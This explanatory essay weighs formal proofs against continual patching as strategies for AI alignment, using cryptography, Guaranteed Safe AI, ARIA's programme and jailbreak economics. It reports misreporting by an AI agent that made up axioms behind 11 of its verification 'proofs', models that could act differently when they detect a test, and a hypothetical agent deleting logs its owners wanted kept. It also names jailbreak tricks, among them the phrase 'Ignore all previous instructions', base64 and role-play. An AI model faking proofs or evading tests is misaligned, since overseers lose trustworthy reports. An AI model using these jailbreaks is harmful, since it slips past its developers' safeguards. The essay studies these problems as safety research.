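# Should AI Alignment Aim for Proofs or for a Cycle of Patching and Retiring Methods?

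## What the question asks and why it is put through cryptography

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, defines alignment as making AI "meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that current work leans towards behaviour. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which an aligned system processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. That definition covers a chatbot that refuses to explain bomb-making but leaves out an agent that is left in charge of a company's servers overnight and deletes logs its owners wanted to keep, although the dispute over proofs and patches concerns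 both.

Nobody can tell whether a large model is aligned by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it. Anyone who plans to rely on one therefore needs assurance, which is the evidence and argument that justify doing so. A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of assurance depends on a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Song and colleagues distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A system can pass verification and fail validation if its specification left out something that mattered.

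A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, given stated assumptions. It covers every case the assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test. A patch is a change that closes a known failure without a proof that it closes similar ones. Suppose a chatbot gives out forbidden instructions when users ask in verse, and its developer trains it to refuse those requests. The developer still does not know whether the chatbot will refuse the same request posed as role-play or written in letters drawn with keyboard characters, both of which Vassilev lists among the tricks attackers use.

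There are three main positions on how far to rely on proofs and on patching. The proofs position is that people should trust powerful AI systems only if someone has proved them safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) subtitled their paper *Provably safe systems* "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. The patching position is that no fixed set of defences will hold, so defenders must keep attacking, repairing and replacing their own safeguards for as long as the system runs. The mixed position is that developers should prove what they can, put other safeguards around it, and plan each method's retirement.

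Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the patching programme in a June 2026 NIST news release about his proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Red teams, groups paid to attack their own side's system, try to find new harmful prompts before real attackers do. Developers update the guardrails against what the red teams find, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make the next successful attack cost more than attackers can afford.

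Part of the mixed position comes from the security researcher Marcel Böhme. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025), he denies that anyone can guarantee a software system is free of flaws, but still considers formal verification worth having. He argues that when an attack gets through, defenders should find out exactly why their tool missed it and harden the tool against the most general version of that attack. In *Guarantees in Security* (2024), he compared this process to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, in which even theorems develop through counterexamples. The other parts of the position are defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure does not cause harm, and the planned end, which comes from how cryptographers retire algorithms.

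### Why cryptography

A cipher, unlike a bridge, has to withstand opponents who study its design and choose whichever input breaks it. Good performance on typical inputs is weak evidence that a system will withstand such opponents. AI developers face them too, in the people who write jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own rules), and possibly in the AI systems themselves, if training has left them with aims the developers did not intend.

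Failures in cryptography also tend to go unnoticed. A broken cipher still encrypts and decrypts correctly, and an eavesdropper has good reason to keep the break secret. German forces kept using the Enigma machine during the Second World War while codebreakers at Bletchley Park read their messages. Alignment has a similar difficulty, because a model that behaves well can produce the same test results as one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

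Cryptographers have long relied on both proofs and replacements. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) recounts how scrutiny of DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s, spurred the development of differential cryptanalysis, which follows how small differences between inputs spread through a cipher. The criteria from that work shaped the competition for DES's successor, AES. Attacks made the later design better, which is roughly what advocates of patching hope for. The proofs position also has a precedent from the 1970s.

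### Rabin's scheme

A security reduction is a proof that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) presented the first public-key system with such a proof. In a public-key system, anybody can encrypt a message with a published number, but only the holder of a matching secret can decrypt it. The better-known RSA system was already in print, and its security seemed to depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but nobody had proved that breaking it required factoring. Rabin found a variant and proved that breaking it was as hard as factoring.

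Alice, who owns the key, picks two large primes p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n = pq. To send her a message m, a number smaller than n, the sender squares m, divides by n and transmits the remainder. This operation is called squaring modulo n. (Rabin's function was x(x + b) for a published b, and completing the square turns it into plain squaring.) To decrypt, Alice needs a square root modulo n. Because she knows p and q, she can take roots modulo each, which is easy, and combine them.

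If p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77. To encrypt the message 10, the sender squares it to get 100, which leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77, so the ciphertext is 23. Alice finds the four square roots of 23 modulo 77, which are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and keeps the one that makes sense as a message.

Those extra roots carry information. Since 45² = 2025 = 26 × 77 + 23, the numbers 45 and 10 have the same square modulo 77, and so

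45² − 10² = (45 − 10)(45 + 10) = 35 × 55

is a multiple of 77. Neither 35 nor 55 is itself a multiple of 77, so one must contain the 7 and the other the 11. The greatest common divisor picks them out: gcd(45 − 10, 77) = gcd(35, 77) = 7. Euclid's ancient method computes such divisors quickly even for numbers hundreds of digits long. The root 67 would have been useless, because 67 is just −10 modulo 77, and gcd(67 − 10, 77) = 1.

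The proof assumes a program that finds square roots modulo n without being given p and q. We pick a random x, square it modulo n and give the program the result. The square is the same for all four roots, so the program's answer cannot depend on which root we started with. Half the time it returns x or −x, which doesn't help. The other half it returns one of the other two roots, and a single gcd then gives a factor of n. The chance that ten tries all fail is 1 in 1,024. Anyone who can decrypt can therefore factor n, so if factoring is infeasible, decryption is too.

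Rabin also calculated that if the program takes F(n) steps, factoring n with it takes about 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps on average. Even if the program succeeded on only one square in a thousand, factoring would take about 2000F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses little security between the hard problem and the scheme, and Rabin's loses very little.

### The same calculation as an attack

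Suppose an attacker can get Alice to decrypt a message and show the result. The attacker picks 10, squares it modulo 77 and sends the result, 23. Alice replies with 45. The attacker computes gcd(45 − 10, 77) = 7, which reveals her secret key, and can now read everything anyone sends her. This is the same argument as the proof, with Alice in place of the hypothetical program.

This is a chosen-ciphertext attack. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, pointed it out soon after Rabin's scheme appeared, according to *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2004), a critique of such proofs. Alice could fall for it without being foolish, for example if the request came from a former business partner who seemed to be recovering data after a crash. Rabin's theorem is still true, because it does not cover an attacker who can ask for decryptions.

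Rabin had seen the danger in digital signatures, where the signer routinely publishes square roots. He did not think it serious, but he had the signer add a random suffix, of 60 bits say, to each message before scrambling it and taking the root, so that an outsider could not choose the number whose root came back. The suffix patched the weakness, but Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) noted in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* that it also invalidated the proof that forging is as hard as factoring, because a forger no longer has to be able to extract the root of any given number.

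Cryptographers once believed that this trade was unavoidable. If a proof turns any forger into a method of factoring, an attacker can apparently always run that method with the real signer in place of the forger. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this by putting a random value into each user's public key and writing a proof that works only if the person running it can choose that value. An attacker can't use the real signer this way, because she signs only under the value already in her own key. *Trading One-Wayness against Chosen-Ciphertext Security in Factoring-Based Encryption* (Paillier and Villar, 2006) proves that the trade is unavoidable for encryption schemes whose public key is a single number to factor, provided the reduction queries the attacker only about that same key. For those schemes, a proof that decryption is as hard as factoring gives a chosen-ciphertext attacker a way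 to recover the secret key.

I think this history should make both camps a little uncomfortable.

The theorem was true but left Alice vulnerable. Nine years later, another proof showed that signatures could have both properties at once.

### What a guarantee rests on

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses Rabin's scheme to distinguish three ways a guarantee can fail.

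A security proof depends on its assumptions. Rabin's theorem holds for n = 77 but offers no protection there, because anyone can factor 77. For large n, it protects Alice only as long as factoring is hard, which nobody has proved, and a large enough quantum computer would make factoring easy. Assumptions about hardware matter too. Böhme gives the example of formally verified code for a provably secure protocol, running on AMD processors with a flaw that came to light in 2023. The flaw leaked data from basic operations between virtual machines, regardless of what had been proved about the code.

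Another is the threat model, which states what an attacker can see, do and compute. This is where Rivest's attack succeeded. Goldwasser and colleagues complained in 1988 that people had been calling signature schemes "secure" without saying against what. They set out four kinds of attack using signed messages and four degrees of success, from forging a signature on one possibly meaningless message to recovering the secret key. Even careful threat models usually omit side channels, such as the power a chip draws while it decrypts.

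The last is the correctness of the proof. MIRI cites a signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published with a security proof in 2007. Hwang and colleagues broke the scheme in 2009. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. Computer checking helps a great deal. In *ShannonProver* (2026), an AI agent searches for a proof and a separate program, EasyCrypt, checks it. The system produced a complete proof for the encryption scheme ChaCha20-Poly1305 in about five hours. Somebody still has to check what a proof assumes. During the work behind *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent reported success on 97.1% of the conditions it had to verify. A manual audit found 11 "proofs" that rested on axioms the agent had made up, and all but one of those were invalid.

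Because an assumption can fail years after a scheme goes into service, cryptographers also need terms for withdrawing one. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a NIST draft for US federal agencies, defines them. People may still use a "deprecated" algorithm, but doing so carries some security risk, which the owner of the data must examine and decide whether to accept. They may no longer use a "disallowed" algorithm for the stated purpose. "Legacy use" lets them decrypt old files or check old signatures but not protect anything new. NIST attaches dates to these changes. Meeting the dates requires crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm in running systems without rebuilding them. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) survey crypto-agility in another NIST paper. On the mixed position, a method for monitoring an AI system would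 move through similar stages.

### Where the comparison may mislead

An encryption scheme carries out a fixed calculation, such as squaring modulo 77, which always turns 10 into 23, and the adversary is always someone else. An AI agent chooses what to do next, and if its training went wrong, it may itself be the adversary, already inside the defences. The comparison with cryptography therefore fits best under Vassilev's narrow definition of alignment, where a guardrail is meant to stop an outsider who types prompts, and much less well for the agent on the company's servers.

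The purpose of encryption is also easy to state. In one standard definition, an attacker who chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them should have little better than an even chance of guessing which it is. "Act as developers and users intend" has no comparable one-sentence definition, and MIRI judged a friendly AI much harder to specify than security because the task involves a lot of philosophy. A proof about what an agent brings about would also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, whereas Rabin needed only arithmetic. Cryptography's definitions look easy partly because researchers have already done the hard work of finding them. They did not settle on these definitions until the 1980s, after schemes without them had failed.

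A less obvious difference is that the defender in cryptography has a secret. Alice can publish every detail of her method and stay safe because she knows p and q and the attacker does not. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests has no such secret, and alignment has no long-studied hard problem to rely on, as Rabin relies on factoring. The damage also has different limits. A broken cipher exposes the data it protected, which can be ruinous, but an agent that fails can take further actions, some of which no later patch will undo.

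## The case for aiming at proofs

If an AI agent can do damage that nobody can repair, its developers need to know in advance that it won't. Supporters of aiming at proofs think that testing cannot give developers that knowledge, because a test that finds no flaws may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong places.

### What testing leaves open

Suppose a driverless car covers a million miles without an accident. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. But this is fairly weak evidence, since a car that averages one crash every million miles has about a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. The estimate also holds only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them, which would make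 the old record a poor guide.

Attackers are harder to guard against because they do not pick inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas. Testers who try a million random prompts have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, but an attacker needs to find it only once and can then share it. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation.

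A model might also behave differently during tests. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how some malware already does this. Security analysts run suspicious programs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The malware looks for signs of one, such as an oddly small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. A capable model could check whether it is being tested by looking for a live internet connection or today's news.

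In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues draw encouragement from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this by calculating with safety margins, which a logician would not call proof. But their proposal is closer to that kind of engineering than its name suggests.

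### Attacks that patches leave open

Many developers of language models rely on safety fine-tuning, extra training on examples of requests that the model should refuse. Williams-King and colleagues think it has turned into an arms race that the defenders are losing. For 22 months, until July 2024, users could get OpenAI's models to drop a developer's instructions by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". OpenAI then trained its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, but other jailbreaks still exploited confusion between the two. Some attackers put the request in another language, or in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Attacking also takes much less work than defending, because a new jailbreak needs only a few sentences, and bloggers keep lists of ones that work, while a new defence requires research and retraining.

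Programmers have faced a similar problem. In the language C, a programmer can set aside space for 100 numbers, which C counts from 0 to 99, and then write to number 100 by mistake. C allows this, and the value overwrites whatever is next in memory, which might be the variable that records whether a user is an administrator. Such memory errors make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, and attackers have found ways past decades of defences. The lasting solutions are to use a language that rules the mistake out, such as Python or Rust (except in Rust code marked "unsafe"), or to prove that the program never makes it.

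This comparison supports redesign at least as much as proof, since a Python programmer gets memory safety without proving anything. It is also unclear what the equivalent redesign of a language model would be. The model receives its instructions and the text it should work on as a single stream, with no firm boundary between them. Williams-King and colleagues see the same flaw in C programs, where an attacker's data can end up running as code.

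Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on formal verification, makes the case for proofs about ordinary software in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). Ammann wants defenders to keep patching but doubts that they can win that way. AI models that hunt for bugs help both sides about equally, but defenders must then get each fix onto old machines and machines that cannot stop running, which gives attackers time to exploit the bug. It is also unclear how many bugs remain. A model recently found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful audits.

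### Hard to find, easy to check

Proofs about software have usually taken too much work. Engineers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, which is fewer than 350 lines per person per year. The case for aiming at proofs depends on AI taking over this work. It is reasonable to let an untrusted AI do so because a proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it.

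A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check the proof by comparing each line with the rules. *Provably safe systems* gives the example of a checker with only 300 lines of code, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding the proof is much harder. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and almost none of them prove anything. Rabin's scheme similarly relies on multiplying primes being much easier than factoring the product.

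So nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. A company could ask an AI it suspects of hostile aims to write a program and a proof that the program is safe. If the proof has a false step, the checker rejects it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

They expected AI to get good at searching for proofs soon, partly because it could break them into pieces. There are about a trillion candidates for a 40-bit proof, but only about two million in total for two 20-bit halves searched separately. This expectation has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

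Machine-made proofs can run to many thousands of steps, and long arguments are usually less reliable than short ones. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, an argument of ten steps is about 99.9% reliable, but one of ten thousand steps is only about 37% reliable. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2005 mailing-list post, which MIRI later quoted, that formal proofs do not lose reliability as they get longer. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that rewrites its own code and has to get every rewrite right.

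The argument works only if a machine does the checking. The faulty signature proof of 2007 was just four pages long, but people checked it rather than a machine. Even then, a bug in the checker or a mistake in the specification would make a ten-step proof as worthless as a long one.

### Machines that run only proved code

The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. In this scheme, a program comes with a proof that it satisfies a specification, such as never accessing memory that belongs to other programs. The receiving machine checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

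Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to AGI and build the check into hardware, so that the chips that run AI would be physically unable to execute a program without a valid proof. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would have similar locks, and tampering with a lock would delete its cryptographic keys. Their example is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. The design software would release only designs proven safe for humans, and neither the synthesiser nor the drones would operate without proofs of safety.

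Humans would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. They argue that networks are good at learning because training can improve them through many small adjustments, but that once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. They hope other AI systems will use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, to extract such algorithms, and then rewrite them as code that comes with a proof.

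Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the "only" path, starting from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer from this theorem, and from the fact that computers have finitely many states, that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful enough AI may discover how.

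For a finite machine with an exact description this is right, and showing it hardly requires Gödel's work. If the property holds, someone could in principle prove it by listing every state the machine can reach and checking each one. But the list may be too long to check in practice. A computer with only 64 bytes of memory has 2⁵¹² possible states, about 10¹⁵⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a system can be safe even though nobody will ever manage to prove it.

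Their better argument rests on the difference between a world that turns out to be safe and one that people have good reason to be confident is safe. A clever adversary can fake test results and manipulate beliefs, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes in more detail what such proofs would cover. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification should ideally come from public deliberation about how much risk to tolerate. The verifier determines whether the outcomes the world model predicts satisfy the specification. At best it produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof that anyone can check, but a sound upper limit on the probability of harm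 also counts as a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest grade | Some grades in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a black-box simulator; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
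| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated red-teaming; 8: a search that shows how much it has left uncovered; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for humans to read |

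A strong guarantee needs a verifier of at least grade 8. Ordinary tests and automated red-teaming reach grade 5 at most, however much effort goes into them. The specification, by contrast, can sometimes be quite simple, because a narrow task may need only a few hand-written rules.

### Following one manoeuvre

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes driving as one of its examples, and some invented numbers show how the process would work. A car is following a van, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car's AI, a neural network that nobody can interpret, proposes closing the gap to 30 metres.

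The world model allows the van to brake at any rate up to 8 m/s². This range is meant to cover everything the van's driver might do, rather than predict what the driver will do, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour. The model also assumes that the car starts braking within half a second of the van and then slows at 6 m/s² or more. The specification is that the gap must never reach zero.

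The verifier has to show that this holds however the driver brakes. A vehicle that brakes at rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a. If the van brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The car travels 10 metres before it starts braking and another 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 metres while braking, or 43.3 metres in total. The gap shrinks by 18.3 metres, leaving 11.7 metres. The car is never slower than the van during this stop, so the gap is smallest at the end. If the van brakes less sharply, it is further along the road at every moment, which leaves more room.

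Those few lines are the proof certificate. A regulator could check them without knowing anything about the neural network, and they cover infinitely many ways of braking, which no test programme could do. With this proof, the car is allowed to close the gap. If the network had proposed a gap of 15 metres, the verifier would have found a counterexample in which the van brakes hard, and the car would have stayed back.

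Now it starts to rain, and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It would need 10 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 60 metres to stop, so the gap would shrink by 35 metres and the car would hit the van. The theorem is still true, but one of its assumptions has failed. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a runtime monitor, a program that keeps comparing measurements with the world model. When the monitor detects that the brakes are weaker than assumed, a backup controller takes over and widens the gap, because just switching off the AI would be dangerous in a moving car.

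They also calculate how uncertainty about the world model weakens a guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000, this is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. One remedy is to deploy the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state, though someone must still justify the value of ε.

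The same process is much harder to apply to a DNA synthesiser. The specification has to exclude sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. No formula like v²/2a describes that relationship, and physics alone would not supply one, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. Critics doubt that anyone can write such models and specifications precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can challenge them.

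### How much its supporters expect from proof

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued in a 2013 post that proof is necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that a friendly AI that its developers have proved correct might work, which allows for mistakes in the specification or the proof, but that without a proof "it definitely won't work". The claim that an AI without a proof will definitely fail is much stronger, and the post offers little support for it beyond the size of the stakes and the precision that proofs provide.

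MIRI's goal was more limited than the slogan suggests. Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify a whole AGI, and thought that proofs might cover only the top layer of an agent, the part that controls the rest. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky probably also meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in it, rather than proofs about what it would do in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does aim at proofs about effects in the world, but it also supports other work. Since nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive, it recommends continuing research on cheap tests alongside research on proofs. It also treats partial successes as valuable, such as a chip that provably works only in certain places.

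Dalrymple and colleagues see political advantages too. Countries that distrust each other could run the same checker on the same certificate, much as parties to nuclear treaties accept limits partly because they can verify each other's compliance. Companies might also have less reason to cut corners, because checking each new system should cost less once researchers have good specifications and verification tools.

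### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach. The programme grew out of *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which argued that testing would be too unreliable to certify powerful AI and that researchers had neglected the alternative. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It would come with the kind of safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

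ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying mathematics. ARIA also set aside £18 million for machine learning and paid for trial applications. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) described nine application teams, including one that would calculate guarantees for AI that manages business processes.

So far the programme has produced mathematics and models, but no gatekeeper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that one of its application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Two of the programme's theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on composing Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls as a system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction, and it proves that the system settles down. In *Safeguarded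 AI*, the programme's revised plan, Ammann hopes that AI will find such proofs for systems as complicated as a power grid, where they are hopeless to write by hand but easy to check.

The programme changed course as AI advanced. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would soon do much of what the £18 million was meant to develop. ARIA therefore cancelled that work and moved the money to verification tools. It also dropped the second round of applications. The plan had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but they did. A gatekeeper protects people only if powerful AI has to pass through it. By May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought timely international agreement on such a requirement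 had become less likely.

ARIA now concentrates on using AI to verify software, starting with cybersecurity, where proofs already have a good record. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, produced verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert red teams could not break. ARIA argues in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that if a program provably does only what its specification allows, an attacker who can only send it data has no vulnerabilities left to find. The argument does not cover phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't involve phishing, other social engineering or compromised suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

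ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The call sets out eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify software for six weeks, then an independent red team attacks it for a week to find gaps in the specifications and threat models.

In August 2026 ARIA moved this area of research into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Safeguarded AI now sits beside ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely. According to a note ARIA added to Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the founding beliefs still hold and the move affected no active funding. Safeguarded AI's earlier change of aim mattered more. It began by trying to prove that an AI's actions in the world would be safe, and now mainly funds people to prove software correct with AI's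 help. It is due to end in late 2027.

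## The case for continual patching and replacement

The case for continual patching is that conditions keep changing. ARIA, for example, rewrote its plan because AI advanced faster than expected and developers released it more freely. Developers also bring out new models, customers find new uses for them, and attackers learn from one another. On this view, safety is ongoing maintenance that nobody can finish before release.

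Even a proof needs upkeep. The proof about the car and the van assumed that no van brakes harder than 8 m/s². If vans with better brakes come onto the market, somebody has to notice, change the figure and run the verifier again. People who favour patching think most safety work is this kind of upkeep.

### A target that moves

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the most general argument for this view. Großmann argues that AI safety is an ongoing challenge that nobody can settle by verifying some property of a model once. One reason is that people disagree about what they want from AI, and their views change. Circumstances change too. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding. The same help might then be useful to someone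 who wants to make a weapon, even though the AI system hasn't changed.

AI systems can also shift the target themselves. As people get used to software that acts on its own, they may come to accept behaviour they would once have objected to. Großmann calls this "performative target shift".

Even if the target stayed fixed, rare failures would remain. If a chatbot fails in one conversation in ten million and holds a hundred million conversations a day, it fails about ten times a day. AI systems that behave well separately also may not behave well together. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well.

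Großmann therefore wants developers and institutions to keep monitoring AI's effects on society, regularly reconsider which uses need restricting, and respond quickly when something goes wrong. For example, if AI agents began to flood a public consultation with comments, their developers and the institution would work out a response together. Waiting for a complete solution to alignment could delay measures that people need now.

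This supports the claim that alignment work never ends, but gives less reason to think the work will succeed. Großmann is nearly as sceptical of filters and monitors as of proofs, and sees technical alignment as one of several forms of risk control.

### Vassilev's cycle

Vassilev's programme deals with a narrower problem, jailbreaks. He proves that no finite set of guardrails stops them all, and concludes that nobody should treat security as a one-time job. Much of the difficulty comes from the ambiguity of ordinary language. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Nobody can test every prompt either, because some models accept enough text at once to fill a library shelf.

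But attackers cannot learn from the theorem which prompts will work, and Vassilev thinks this gives defenders a chance. Red teams constantly search for such prompts, and each time developers update the guardrails to block one, others that used to work may fail too. If a jailbreak gets a model to write malware, for example, developers might retrain the model, filter its output, or stop the surrounding application from running the code. According to *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), the owner of a new attack detector must deal with ways round it as soon as people discover them.

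Attackers are then left looking for zero-day exploits, which use weaknesses that the defenders don't know about. In the NIST release, Vassilev says that finding and using these in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a nation state. Jailbreaks are unlikely ever to require such resources, since the ways of hiding harmful intent in language are, he says, "effectively limitless".

A company might let its customer-service agent open only one customer's file at a time, so that a successful attack exposes one file rather than the whole database.

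### Making attacks too expensive

An example with invented numbers shows what it would take to price attackers out, which Vassilev calls an "economic equilibrium". A criminal gang can earn $1,000 a day from a working jailbreak, and the developer takes 20 days to notice and close it, so each jailbreak is worth $20,000. Each attempt to find one costs $5 and one in 1,000 succeeds, so the gang can expect to spend $5,000 per jailbreak, for a profit of $15,000.

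The developer's red team then finds the weakness that 90% of the working prompts exploit, and the developer patches it. Now only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the expected cost is $50,000, and a gang that weighs this cost against the likely gain gives up.

| Invented situation | Cost per attempt | Attempts needed on average | Expected cost | Payoff | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | $5 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
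| After the patch | $5 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
| AI makes attempts ten times cheaper | $0.50 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| The developer also closes jailbreaks in 4 days | $0.50 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |

When AI makes searching ten times cheaper, the gang's search costs fall back to what they were before the patch, and the patch no longer deters it. The developer could respond with another patch that makes working prompts ten times rarer still. Cheaper searching also helps the red team, but the red team has to find most of the weaknesses, while the gang needs only one. Alternatively, the developer could close jailbreaks in 4 days instead of 20, which would reduce the payoff to $4,000 and make the attack lose money again. So quick recovery can deter attackers as well as limit damage.

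It may not be enough for one company to do this. Vassilev points out that when attackers find a weakness in one company's system, somebody usually exploits it in another's soon afterwards. If the gang's jailbreak works on three companies' chatbots for four days each, the gang earns $12,000 and the attack is profitable again.

These calculations are less reassuring when the attackers want to hurt people rather than make money. A terrorist group will probably spend whatever it has, even if the cost could put off a criminal entirely. After the patch, a group with $10,000 can afford 2,000 attempts at $5 each, which gives it about an 18% chance of finding a working prompt. At 50 cents each, it can afford 20,000 attempts, and its chance rises to about 86%.

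### Learning from deployment

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, releases systems in steps and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, lists this practice first among the things the company needs to do.

OpenAI explained its reasons in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could practise for AGI only by treating existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, so OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each offering lessons for the next. OpenAI also builds revision into its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests models before release, so that it can drop obsolete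 safety methods. This approach does not rule out proofs, and OpenAI suggests that future AI might make formal verification practical.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also objected that the statement tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Releasing models by default in this way is close to the reverse of the proofs position.

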